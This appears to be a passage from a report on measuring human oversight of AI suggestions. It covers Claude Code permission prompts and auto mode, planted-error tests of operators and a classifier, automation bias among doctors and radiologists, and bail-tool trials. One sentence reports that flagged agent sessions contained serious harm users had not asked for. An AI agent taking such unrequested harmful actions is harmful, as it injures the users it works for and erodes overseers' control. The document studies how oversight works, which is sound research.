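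The change of default also makes a session without prompts a less reliable sign of what the operator decided. Before August, it usually meant that somebody had chosen to turn prompts off. Now it may only mean that the operator never opened the settings. In some companies the operator has no say, because administrators can fix the mode for everyone. Garner Health, a customer that Anthropic cites, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. When the operator did not choose the mode, an inventory of decisions should record that the vendor or the employer decided that commands need no human approval.

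The switch provides a useful comparison for anyone with the data. Users who had left the default alone lost their prompts on 14 August, a date they did not choose. If people move from approving to monitoring, these users should have interrupted the agent more often after that date. If their interruptions stayed flat, no other oversight replaced the prompts.

Monitoring isn't always possible, either. Nuro, another customer, lets research agents run overnight, when nobody is awake to interrupt them, and return finished pull requests by morning. Users decide the goal beforehand and judge the result afterwards, so a measurement of their control has to concentrate on those two levels.

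### Who plans and who executes

Permission settings govern single commands, which mostly concern execution. The best data on the wider division of labour are the June 2026 figures quoted earlier, in which users make about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. They come from about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, before the default changed.

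In a typical session, the user sent about four messages and Claude took about ten actions in response to each, or about 40 in total. Claude took about eight actions per message when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. In around 2% of sessions, Claude averaged more than 100 actions per message.

The figures for expertise suggest that a long chain of actions does not mean the user has lost control. Experts' requests set off more than twice as many actions as novices' and produced about five times as much text. Hard evidence, such as passing tests, showed that 15% of novices' sessions achieved what the user wanted, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value to reach these percentages. A person who can specify precisely what she wants may decide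 more with one message than a novice does by approving ten actions.

The expertise ratings are partly circular, though. Claude judged expertise by how precisely people framed their instructions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Users who steer well are therefore more likely to be rated as experts, so the study can't show that expertise causes good steering.

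The figures also leave out the sessions in which users probably decide least. Anthropic excluded much automated use and cases where someone sends a single instruction from the command line without a conversation, which it acknowledges are a substantial share of activity. In the remaining sessions, a model read the transcripts and judged who made the decisions. Its labels mostly agreed with a stronger model's, but many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably, so there is no firm human standard to check them against.

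### How much of the work an AI leads

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research and development AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI collaborated on over 90% of the research, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

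Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, and Claude led this work under human supervision. The result therefore depends on the information available to the rating models and how they distinguished leading from helping. They could credit Claude with an approach that a researcher had chosen in a meeting with no written record. They could also find human involvement where there was none, as Claude did in the February study.

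A label like "led" can also change faster than the work it describes. If Claude's share of every project grew from 45% to 55%, the number of projects in which Claude did most of the work would jump from none to all. Some of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may reflect projects crossing such a threshold, although the rise is too large to dismiss as an artefact without evidence.

The share of code that an AI writes is a different quantity and usually much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. It also distinguishes three kinds of work that employees take on as they gain experience. At first they carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing an export button. Later they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people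 decide which problems are worth working on.

If an engineer asks Claude to repair the export button and merges the result, Claude has written all of the code but decided nothing about what the team should work on. The share of code written by AI also counts every line equally, although one line can set the policy for a whole system and a thousand others may be routine tests. Some of the most important decisions, such as abandoning an experiment, produce no code. An AI could therefore write only half of a company's code and still choose most of its projects.

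Another internal experiment came closer to measuring judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article presents this score both as a test of whether Claude could choose a better step and as the rate at which it matched the researcher's judgement. If Claude made the same choice 64% of the time, that is close to a baseline agreement rate, and researchers who delegated such choices would get a different step from their own about a third of the time. If Claude's choice was better 64% of the time, delegating might improve the research, but people would direct less of it.

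Outsiders can so far check little of this. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Faster research also doesn't show that people have less control, since they may still choose every direction it takes.

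## Planting wrong suggestions to see whether they are caught

An operator may receive every suggestion and still let the wrong ones through. Investigators can't measure the operator's catch rate (*c* in the earlier formula) from an acceptance log alone, so they plant wrong suggestions and count how many she stops.

### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners, who search X-ray images of baggage, hardly ever see a real bomb. Many airports therefore test them every day with threat image projection, which superimposes a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife on the image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual rate at 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item is fake. If it is, the screener examines the bag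 again without it; otherwise the bag gets a further search. The system records each fake item as a hit or a miss.

At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum hit rate to take extra training and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Some airports also attach rewards or penalties to these scores.

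A score on fake items is useful only if it predicts performance on real ones. Buser and colleagues checked this with covert tests, in which an airport sends people through security with real prohibited items. They had data on almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and covert test results for 474 of those screeners. Scores on the planted images predicted covert test results. Mitroff and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

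### Running the test in an office

To test the clerk in the benefits office, an investigator first has to choose which errors to plant. The system's own past mistakes are the best source, because invented errors tend to be cruder than the ones the software makes. A second expert should confirm that each file contains enough information to expose the error. The set should also include omissions, such as a recommendation that overlooks a disability payment.

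The investigator then mixes the planted files into the clerk's queue at random positions and at a low rate. If the clerk reads sixty files a day, a 2% rate gives her an average of 1.2 planted files a day. If every fifth file were wrong, she would soon learn to expect errors and read differently.

Planted errors must not take effect, and the simplest safeguard is to put them in files about invented applicants, which the payment system ignores. The log should mark these files so that nobody counts them in the ordinary acceptance rate. It should also record the clerk's reason for each rejection, because a clerk who returns a file for a missing signature hasn't found the mistake in the income calculation.

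The investigator also needs planted suggestions that are correct, because a clerk who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate:

| Clerk | Wrong suggestions stopped | Correct suggestions rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Reads the files | 90% | 2% | 88 points |

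Some airport systems can do this too. They insert complete stored images of bags, some of which contain nothing dangerous, instead of adding a fake gun to the image of a real bag.

With both rates in hand, the investigator can return to the ordinary log and estimate how often the AI is wrong. If *A* is the acceptance rate and *f* the share of correct suggestions the operator rejects, the earlier formula rearranges to:

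error rate = (1 − *f* − *A*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

Suppose the clerk accepts 96% of real recommendations, stops 60% of planted errors and rejects 1% of correct suggestions. The AI's error rate is then (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01), or about 5%. She misses 40% of those errors, so she approves a wrong recommendation in about 2% of all files, a little over one a day. The estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

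### How many errors to plant

For a catch rate *p* measured on *n* planted errors, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

In a test of Claude Code described below, 143 of 1,053 people stopped a planted command. The catch rate *p* is 0.136 and its standard error is 0.0106, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 15.7%. If 3 of 22 people had stopped the command, the catch rate would also be 13.6%, but the interval, calculated with a small-sample method, would run from about 5% to 33%.

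A perfect score is also weak evidence when the sample is small. An operator who misses 10% of errors has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 in a row. If she catches all 30 planted errors, her miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a miss rule out only miss rates above 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss.

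Comparing operators with one another also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. When almost everyone catches almost everything, the small differences in scores are mostly chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but a score used to decide whether someone must retrain should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9.

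The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability *r*₂ of a test *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*₁:

*r*₂ = *k r*₁ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁)

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes a test 3.9 times as long. If the airport figures applied to the clerk, she would need more than a year of tests:

| Purpose | Planted errors | Working days at 1.2 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out a miss rate above 10%, if she misses none | 30 | 25 |
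| Reliability of 0.7 | 100 | 83 |
| Rule out a miss rate above 1%, if she misses none | 300 | 250 |
| Reliability of 0.9 | 386 | 322 |

An office with twenty clerks could collect 300 results in under three weeks, enough for a useful team figure but not for a useful figure on any one clerk. The confidence interval should be wider than the simple formula gives, because fifteen results from one person contain less information about the team than one result each from fifteen people.

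### A dangerous command in Claude Code

In 2026, Anthropic applied the method to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

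The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
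| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how much the testers would have added as a second check behind the classifier. They stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that got past it, which would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only those few commands might pay more attention to each, but this experiment didn't test that.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected or the classifier blocked, so the classifier may have scored well partly by blocking too much. Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts in general. If the testers rejected harmless prompts about that often, they did take some notice of the danger.

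Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People may stop reading after dozens of harmless prompts, or the late group may have contained more careless people from the start, because testers who click "approve" without reading get through more prompts. Assigning the position of the dangerous command at random would help to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement how it chose the position.

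The interval of 11.5% to 15.7% accounts only for chance in which testers took part. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and with nothing to lose they may have approved commands they would stop at work. They may also have had less feel for what belonged in an unfamiliar project. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Showing each tester the same command afterwards and asking whether it was dangerous would have helped separate those who had failed to read it from those who lacked the knowledge to stop it.

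Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Radiologists and wrong readings

Medical researchers have planted errors in small experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

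| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups perform almost equally well when the suggestions are right, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would see little difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the images wrong.

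Every image came with a suggestion, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of the same 12 images the radiologists would have misread unaided. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes this baseline. Nine readers looked for weak spots in brain arteries with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless features. In the cases with false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

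Errors of omission can be just as damaging. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The missing mark apparently affected where they searched, before they judged what they saw.

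Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used a design that other researchers could copy. With the help of a language model, they wrote 15 fictional breast cases in two versions each, one with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Twenty radiology residents, assigned at random, saw one version of each case. Because both versions describe the same patient, a difference in accuracy between them can't come from one set of cases being harder.

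The ten early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sensible and 45.3% when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. The early-stage residents had less confidence in the wrong estimates, with a median of 3 out of 5 compared with 4 for the right ones, but their doubt often wasn't enough to make them overrule the estimate. The sample is small, and the residents read written descriptions instead of images.

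### Doctors and faulty language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and was free to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six patients.

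The doctors with faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the control group, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the control group. These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because the advice was faulty in only three of the six cases. If the doctors did as well as the control group on the other three, they got the first diagnosis right in about 62% of the faulty ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

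Both groups had advice, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice, and some of the gap may come from good advice helping the second group rather than bad advice harming the first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows how large the baseline can be. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They had an AI assistant in about half of these, and in the rest it ran in the background where they couldn't see it.

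When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong first diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because misleading cases mislead both people and software. The difference is 17 percentage points, so attributing every matching error in the first group to the AI would overstate its effect more than threefold. Even the 17-point difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

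Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or design-limited studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The experiments found effects in the same direction, but their percentages depend on the cases chosen and shouldn't be assumed to hold on a hospital ward.

### A child-welfare hotline with wrong risk scores

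Sometimes a system makes wrong suggestions without anyone planting them, and an investigator can identify them afterwards. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes such a case at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, software gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. If a child's score for risk of removal from home was 18 or above, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

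The county later discovered that the software had been reading some records as zero, so some scores on the workers' screens were wrong, though most were only slightly off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the software should have displayed and compared both versions with the workers' decisions.

Workers' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score crossed the threshold for supervisor approval, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

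Workers were less consistent in correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They closed the other 43% of the wrongly marked cases with a supervisor's approval. Overestimates below the highest scores made little difference to what workers did.

Both the software and the workers influenced which cases were investigated. After the software was introduced, the workers investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score was above the threshold, up from 58%, while the overall share of cases they investigated stayed at around 45%.

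Workers could have done all this without noticing the fault. Someone who listens to the caller and reads the family's records will often reach a decision close to the one the correct score would have supported. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers could do this. They still had the call and the original records, where the information was correct. They had also learned the job before the software existed, so the result may not hold for people hired later. And the score came without an explanation. An explanation could have exposed the zeros, or it could have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

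A "wrong" score here is one that differed from the software's intended output, which could itself be mistaken about the child. Follow-up visits partly support the intended scores. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those the software had underestimated and in 15% of the others. However, records change as a case develops, so a recalculated score may include facts discovered only because someone investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the zeros.

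### Rare errors, obvious errors and operators who know

People miss rare things more often than common ones. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also raised fewer false alarms and looked at fewer objects in each image.

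If operators catch fewer wrong suggestions and also reject fewer correct ones, this suggests that they have become more reluctant to object, not worse at spotting errors. Signal detection theory, the usual statistical framework for such tasks, measures ability separately from this reluctance as *d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. An operator who stops 60% of wrong suggestions and rejects 5% of correct ones has a *d*′ of 1.9. If errors then become rarer and she stops 40% of wrong suggestions and rejects 1.6% of correct ones, her *d*′ is still 1.9, but she now misses 60% of wrong suggestions instead of 40%.

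This is a reason to distrust catch rates from laboratories, where errors are common. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. An operator whose system errs once in a hundred cases may catch a smaller share of the errors. People who see a system err often can also lose trust in it and start to reject its good advice, which is the opposite of the bias researchers want to measure.

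Planted errors can also be too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 airport images with fake threats, and 34% of the images looked artificial or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags. Screeners who learn the signs of a fake can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. An investigator can check for this by calculating a separate catch rate for the planted errors that independent judges find realistic. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its fake images each year so that screeners could not memorise them.

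Operators who know about a test tend to be more careful. This inflates the result of a one-off test, because the extra care ends when the test does. Airports test continuously, so the extra care is part of the normal job and the score describes it fairly. An office that plants errors for a month and then stops has measured only how its clerks perform while they are being tested. Small details of an experiment can also make people more careful. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked residents to rate their confidence in the AI's estimate for every case, which may have prompted them to question it more than they would have on a busy ward.

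### Planting errors in live care

De-Arteaga and colleagues write that a randomised field trial of wrong risk scores would not be ethically feasible. A deliberately lowered score could leave a child in danger. The airport method avoids this problem because the fake gun exists only on the screen and the passenger loses at most a few seconds.

A hospital can't copy this by adding a wrong dose to a real patient's chart. Even if the software intercepts the prescription, a nurse may read the chart in the meantime, or the doctor may remember the wrong figure the next day. It is safer to put an invented patient in the doctor's normal queue, with a record that the pharmacy and the laboratory ignore. For radiologists, a hospital can use old scans whose outcome it already knows. Both methods take time that the operator could have spent on real cases. At eight minutes a file, 1.2 planted files a day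 would take the benefits clerk almost ten minutes.

One argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a hospital using an AI system already exposes patients to the system's natural errors, and without a test it doesn't know how many of them its doctors catch. Refusing to test avoids the risks of the experiment, but patients still face those errors. The argument is stronger for tests with invented patients than for tests that alter a real patient's record, because a hospital can use invented patients to measure the catch rate without putting anyone's treatment at risk.

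Operators also deserve some protection, because employees can't refuse a test at work as easily as volunteers can refuse one in a study. An employer can announce that some cases will be planted without revealing when, and tell the operator that a case was planted as soon as she has decided on it. After such an announcement, though, a doctor who suspects that an odd case is a test may give it less urgency than a real patient needs. Employers should also be slow to punish operators for missing planted errors. Among operators who catch 90% of errors on average, about one in eight will miss four or more out of twenty by chance.

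## Comparing decisions made with and without the AI

Planted errors show whether an operator stops wrong suggestions, but not how much ordinary suggestions influence her decisions. Measuring that influence requires finding out what she would have decided without them. One way is to run the AI on every case but show its suggestions for only a random half. Another is to have the operator answer first, then see the suggestion and answer again.

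### Hiding half of the suggestions

In the benefits office, the software could produce a recommendation for all sixty of the clerk's daily files and display it in a random thirty. The log stores the recommendation either way. The share of hidden recommendations that the clerk happens to match is her baseline agreement, and:

AI influence = agreement with shown suggestions − baseline agreement

If she matches 90% of the hidden recommendations and 94% of the ones she sees, showing them raises her agreement by 4 points.

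Baseline agreement can be high by chance alone. If the clerk and the software each grant 90% of applications, they will agree on 82% of files even if each picks the refusals at random (0.9² + 0.1²).

The random choice makes the two halves comparable. If a manager displayed the recommendation only for difficult files, a difference in agreement could come from the difficulty of the files instead of the display. An office that cannot withhold recommendations can run the software on files the clerk decided before the office adopted it. This takes less work, but the rules, the applicants and the clerk's experience may have changed since then.

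Small influences take many files to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from *p*₀ to *p*₁, at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs about this many cases:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250 files in each half, or 42 working days at sixty files a day. Detecting a rise from 70% to 72% takes about 8,100 files in each half, which is more than a working year.

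### The Dane County bail trial

The Dane County bail trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues used this design. After an arrest, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person on a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail.

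*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains how the same team assigned the cases. A court employee numbered each case in order of arrival, and staff calculated the scores for every case. If the number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. Prosecutors could not manipulate the number. The published results are interim and cover 1,891 people from the first twelve months.

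| Judge's decision | Tool recommends signature bond | Tool recommends cash bail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation hidden:** signature bond | 510 | 195 | 705 |
| **Recommendation hidden:** cash bail | 89 | 149 | 238 |
| **Recommendation shown:** signature bond | 543 | 162 | 705 |
| **Recommendation shown:** cash bail | 70 | 173 | 243 |

These counts give the agreement rates reported earlier: (510 + 149) ÷ 943 = 69.9% without the recommendation and (543 + 173) ÷ 948 = 75.5% with it. The difference is 5.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points.

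The two rates are easy to mix up. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives 70% as the rate at which judges in the trial followed recommendations they had received. In the trial's own table, 70% is the rate at which judges' decisions matched the recommendations when they had not received them.

The 5.6 points are also a net figure. The recommendation may have moved the judge towards it in some cases and away from it in others, and the table shows only the difference. If it never pushed the judge away, it changed 5.6% of decisions, or nearly one in five of the 30.1% in which the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it (5.6 ÷ 30.1 = 19%). If it sometimes pushed the judge away, it changed more than 5.6%. The two agreement rates alone would allow a change in more than half of decisions, but only if the judge very often did the opposite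 of the recommendation simply because it was there.

When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43.3% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 51.6% after seeing it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge gave one in 85.1% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 88.6% after seeing it. These shifts were in opposite directions and almost cancelled out, leaving 705 signature bonds in each group. Comparing only the overall bail rate would have suggested that the tool had no influence, although it apparently changed which defendants got cash bail.

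The estimate has two weaknesses that any office copying the design would share. The printout contained background information as well as a recommendation, so the 5.6 points measure the effect of the whole sheet. The judge also saw the tool's advice in about half the cases, and could have learned what it tends to recommend and applied that to the others. This would raise baseline agreement and make the measured influence too low. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that one case did not affect the next, and analysed only first arrests to make this more plausible.

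### When the decision hides the outcome

The recommendation changed some decisions, but it is harder to find out whether it improved them. If the judge gives a signature bond, the court later learns whether the person returned and stayed out of trouble, but if the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done with a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Because nobody can count the needless cash bails, nobody can calculate how often a judge is right.

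Random assignment offers a way to calculate the difference between two groups, even though the error rate of each remains unknown. Imai and colleagues' preliminary counts for new crimes, which the team later updated, can serve as an example:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Signature bond, then a new crime** | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| **Signature bond, no new crime** | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
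| **Cash bail** | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Some share of people, *s*, would commit no new crime if they received a signature bond. Because the case number determined each person's group, *s* should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Without the recommendation, 52.4% of people received a signature bond and then committed no new crime, so the share who needlessly received cash bail was *s* − 52.4%. With the recommendation, it was *s* − 53.1%. Nobody knows *s*, but it cancels when we subtract, so needless cash bail fell by 0.7 points. The share who received a signature bond and then committed a new crime fell by 1.1 points, so both kinds of error together fell by about 1.7 points.

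By my simple calculation from these counts the standard error is about 3.7 points, so a fall of 1.7 could easily be chance.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the updated data, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and found no significant change in the judge's errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Their method also counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if the person paid the bail and offended anyway.

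No group in the trial had the tool decide alone. Where the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail, the outcome under the tool's choice is unknown, so the researchers calculated the lowest and highest error rates that fit the data. They could still conclude that the tool alone would have imposed significantly more needless cash bail than the judge did. For new violent crime, it would also have made significantly more errors in total. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly better only if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then fails to appear.

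The same calculation works for any tool that can produce a recommendation for each case, including one the court never used. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to the language model Llama 3, which was also harsher than the judge. These results concern all the judge's decisions together, and the value of individual overrides needs a separate test.

### Stronger influence in Kentucky

Bail judges in Kentucky seem to have responded much more strongly to a recommendation. They already had access to each defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) when a new policy in June 2011 added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this policy as a natural experiment. She compared the change in decisions about these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, whom the recommendation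 did not cover.

Lenient decisions, meaning those without money bail, rose by about 50% for people at low and moderate risk. Part of this rise may have come from the policy's requirement that judges consider the risk levels, which they had apparently done in only about 80% of cases before. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, those close to the line between moderate and high risk. These increases are relative, so if judges had been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 39 to 42.

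The method of calculating risk had not changed, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that it made mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. Consistent with this explanation, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low risk.

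The gap between Kentucky and Dane County is partly due to Dane County's high starting rate. There, a recommendation for a signature bond raised the share of people who received one from 85.1% to 88.6%, a relative increase of 4%. Even if the judge had given a signature bond to everyone in this group, the increase would have been only 17%. Albright's estimate also concerns marginal cases, where a judge is most likely to waver, while the Dane County average includes many obvious ones.

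The recommendations probably carried different weight as well. Kentucky's came from a policy that applied to its judges generally, which offers some protection to a judge who follows it. Dane County's came on a printout that appeared in every second case as part of an experiment, which offers less protection. Albright also estimated only the effect of adding a recommendation to existing risk levels, while the Dane County trial introduced the risk information and the recommendation together. That should have made the effect in Dane County larger, if anything.

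Both estimates are uncertain. The Dane County trial used random assignment, but it covered only one county and its data are interim. Albright's result depends on the assumption that nothing else in June 2011 affected low-risk and high-risk defendants differently. Influence can also change over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a sentencing tool in Virginia lost influence over the years, and they conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on judges so far. Albright, however, cites a study of US immigration detention in which release rates halved after the authorities removed recommendations to release, although the risk predictions changed at the same time.

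An organisation therefore can't rely on estimates of AI influence from elsewhere. It can improve on both designs by randomly assigning cases to three groups: no AI output, a score only, and a score with a recommendation. The difference between the last two groups would show how much the recommendation affects operators' decisions beyond the effect of the score.

### Hidden alerts in Nairobi's clinics

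A study in Kenya withheld an AI's output from some clinicians, rather than on some cases. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it but doesn't have to change anything.

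*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, the software ran in "shadow mode", logging the same alerts without displaying them.

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last signal on some part of the visit was still red. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups. It later fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't. Penda would have known the 20% figure from the first group's log alone, but not that it would have been 40% without the alerts.

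This 20-point difference reflects the combined influence of the alerts and the managers who wanted clinicians to act on them. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool and some training, the gap was small. It grew after Penda made the tool faster, told clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues', and arranged coaching. Clinicians can also clear some alerts by writing more in the notes, without treating the patient any differently.

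The alerts also affected decisions made before they appeared. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Among those without it, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid triggering the alerts, and a log of acceptances and overrides would not record this influence.

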